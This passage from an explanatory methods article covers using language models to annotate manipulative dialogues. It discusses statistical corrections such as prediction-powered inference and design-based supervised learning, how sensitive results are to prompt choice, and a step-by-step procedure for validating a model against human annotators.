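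This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method can also estimate other quantities, such as the difference between two groups of speakers, and provides confidence intervals. It removes the model's bias on average, however poor the model is, but a poor model makes the estimate imprecise. The corrected 6% has a margin of about ±4.5 percentage points, while the 500 human labels alone give 5% with a margin of ±1.9, so the researcher would do better to ignore this model. A model that caught 90% of manipulation and wrongly flagged 1% of other dialogues would reduce the margin to about ±1.1, as much as tripling the number of human labels would (our calculations). Later versions of the method give the model's labels less weight when they carry little information.

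Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues proposed in the same year, uses a similar correction but lets researchers give some dialogues a higher chance of human labelling than others. They might label one in five flagged dialogues and one in 50 of the rest. The method starts with the model's label for each dialogue, 1 for manipulative and 0 for harmless. If a person also labelled the dialogue, the method subtracts the model's label from the human label, divides the result by the dialogue's chance of selection, and adds that to the model's label.

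For example, if the model labels a flagged dialogue 1 and the person labels it 0, the value becomes 1 − 1/0.2, or −4. That makes no sense as a label, but it accounts for similar errors that nobody checked, and the values average out to the right answer over the whole collection. The calculation requires each dialogue's chance of selection, here 0.2, so the team must set and record those chances in advance.

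Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so they can't fix a bad codebook or a bias that the annotators share. They correct totals and comparisons but leave individual labels unchanged. In the example, most of the flagged dialogues would still be harmless, and a detector trained on them would learn the model's mistakes.

### How the choice of prompt changes the answer

Small changes to the choice of model, the wording of the instructions or the examples can reverse the result of a test. One dataset that Calderon and colleagues used contains judgements of the emotional support that language models gave to queer youth. In repeated tests with three annotators and 100 items, adding four examples to the prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's average share of wins against the annotators from 0.02 to 0.61 but reduced GPT-4o's from 0.55 to 0.03. Both models are old, but Omar and colleagues found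 that prompts still mattered in 2026. The number of passing pairings of model and dataset rose from 71 to 95 when they counted each model's best prompting method on each dataset.

Some of those extra passes may be due to better prompts and others to luck. If each of five prompts had an independent 5% chance of passing when it shouldn't, at least one would pass 23% of the time (our calculation). A model tends to make similar mistakes across different prompts, so the real figure is probably lower, but still above 5%.

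The choice of model and prompt also affects conclusions drawn from the labels. In 2025, Joachim Baumann and colleagues called this problem "LLM hacking". They used 18 language models to repeat 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. The most capable models led to a wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three, and small models for about half. This can happen by accident, since each choice of model and prompt may seem reasonable, but a researcher who wants a particular result can also keep trying prompts until one produces it.

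### A procedure for validating a model

A team that wants to use a model for a dataset like LegalCon could work in this order:

1. **Write the rule for acceptance.** For example, the model may label a technique only if it passes the alternative annotator test with an allowance of 0.15, finds at least 70% of the dialogues that a human majority gave that technique, and wrongly flags no more than 5% of the others. The last two conditions exclude a program that always answers "no". The rule should also state how much uncertainty is acceptable.
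2. **Have people label a random sample blind.** At least three annotators should label dialogues from the collection that the model will process, without seeing its output. The sample must be large enough for rare techniques. If a technique appears in 10% of dialogues, 500 dialogues provide about 50 examples, and a detection rate of 70% then has a margin of about ±13 percentage points (our calculation).
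3. **Freeze the model and the prompt.** The team can try out prompts on a separate part of the sample. It should then record the exact model version, instructions and settings, and run them once on the dialogues it has kept back. If the team revises the prompt after seeing those results, it needs new dialogues for the next test.
4. **Report each technique separately.** One team in the PsyDefDetect competition labelled 67.6% of messages correctly but had a macro F1 of only 0.330, because one label covers about half of the messages and the team did badly on rarer ones. On the judgements of emotional support, every model that Calderon and colleagues tested passed on sensitivity and every one failed on four of the other nine aspects. A model might similarly be fit to label guilt-tripping but not gaslighting.
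5. **Apply the rule as written.** People should label any technique on which the model fails. If the model is going to assist them, the team should hide its suggestions for a random group of dialogues throughout the project.
6. **Keep people labelling a small random share.** These labels make it possible to correct totals, and they show whether the model does worse on later dialogues than on the original sample.
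7. **Repeat the test when anything changes.** A new model version, a revised codebook or a new source of dialogues can each change the errors. The team should compare old and new labels dialogue by dialogue, because overall accuracy can stay the same while the mistakes move from one technique to another. It should also keep some test dialogues unpublished, since later models may learn from public ones. Huang and colleagues released their opening questions but withheld 229 longer conversations, so they could check whether newer models had improved only on the public questions.
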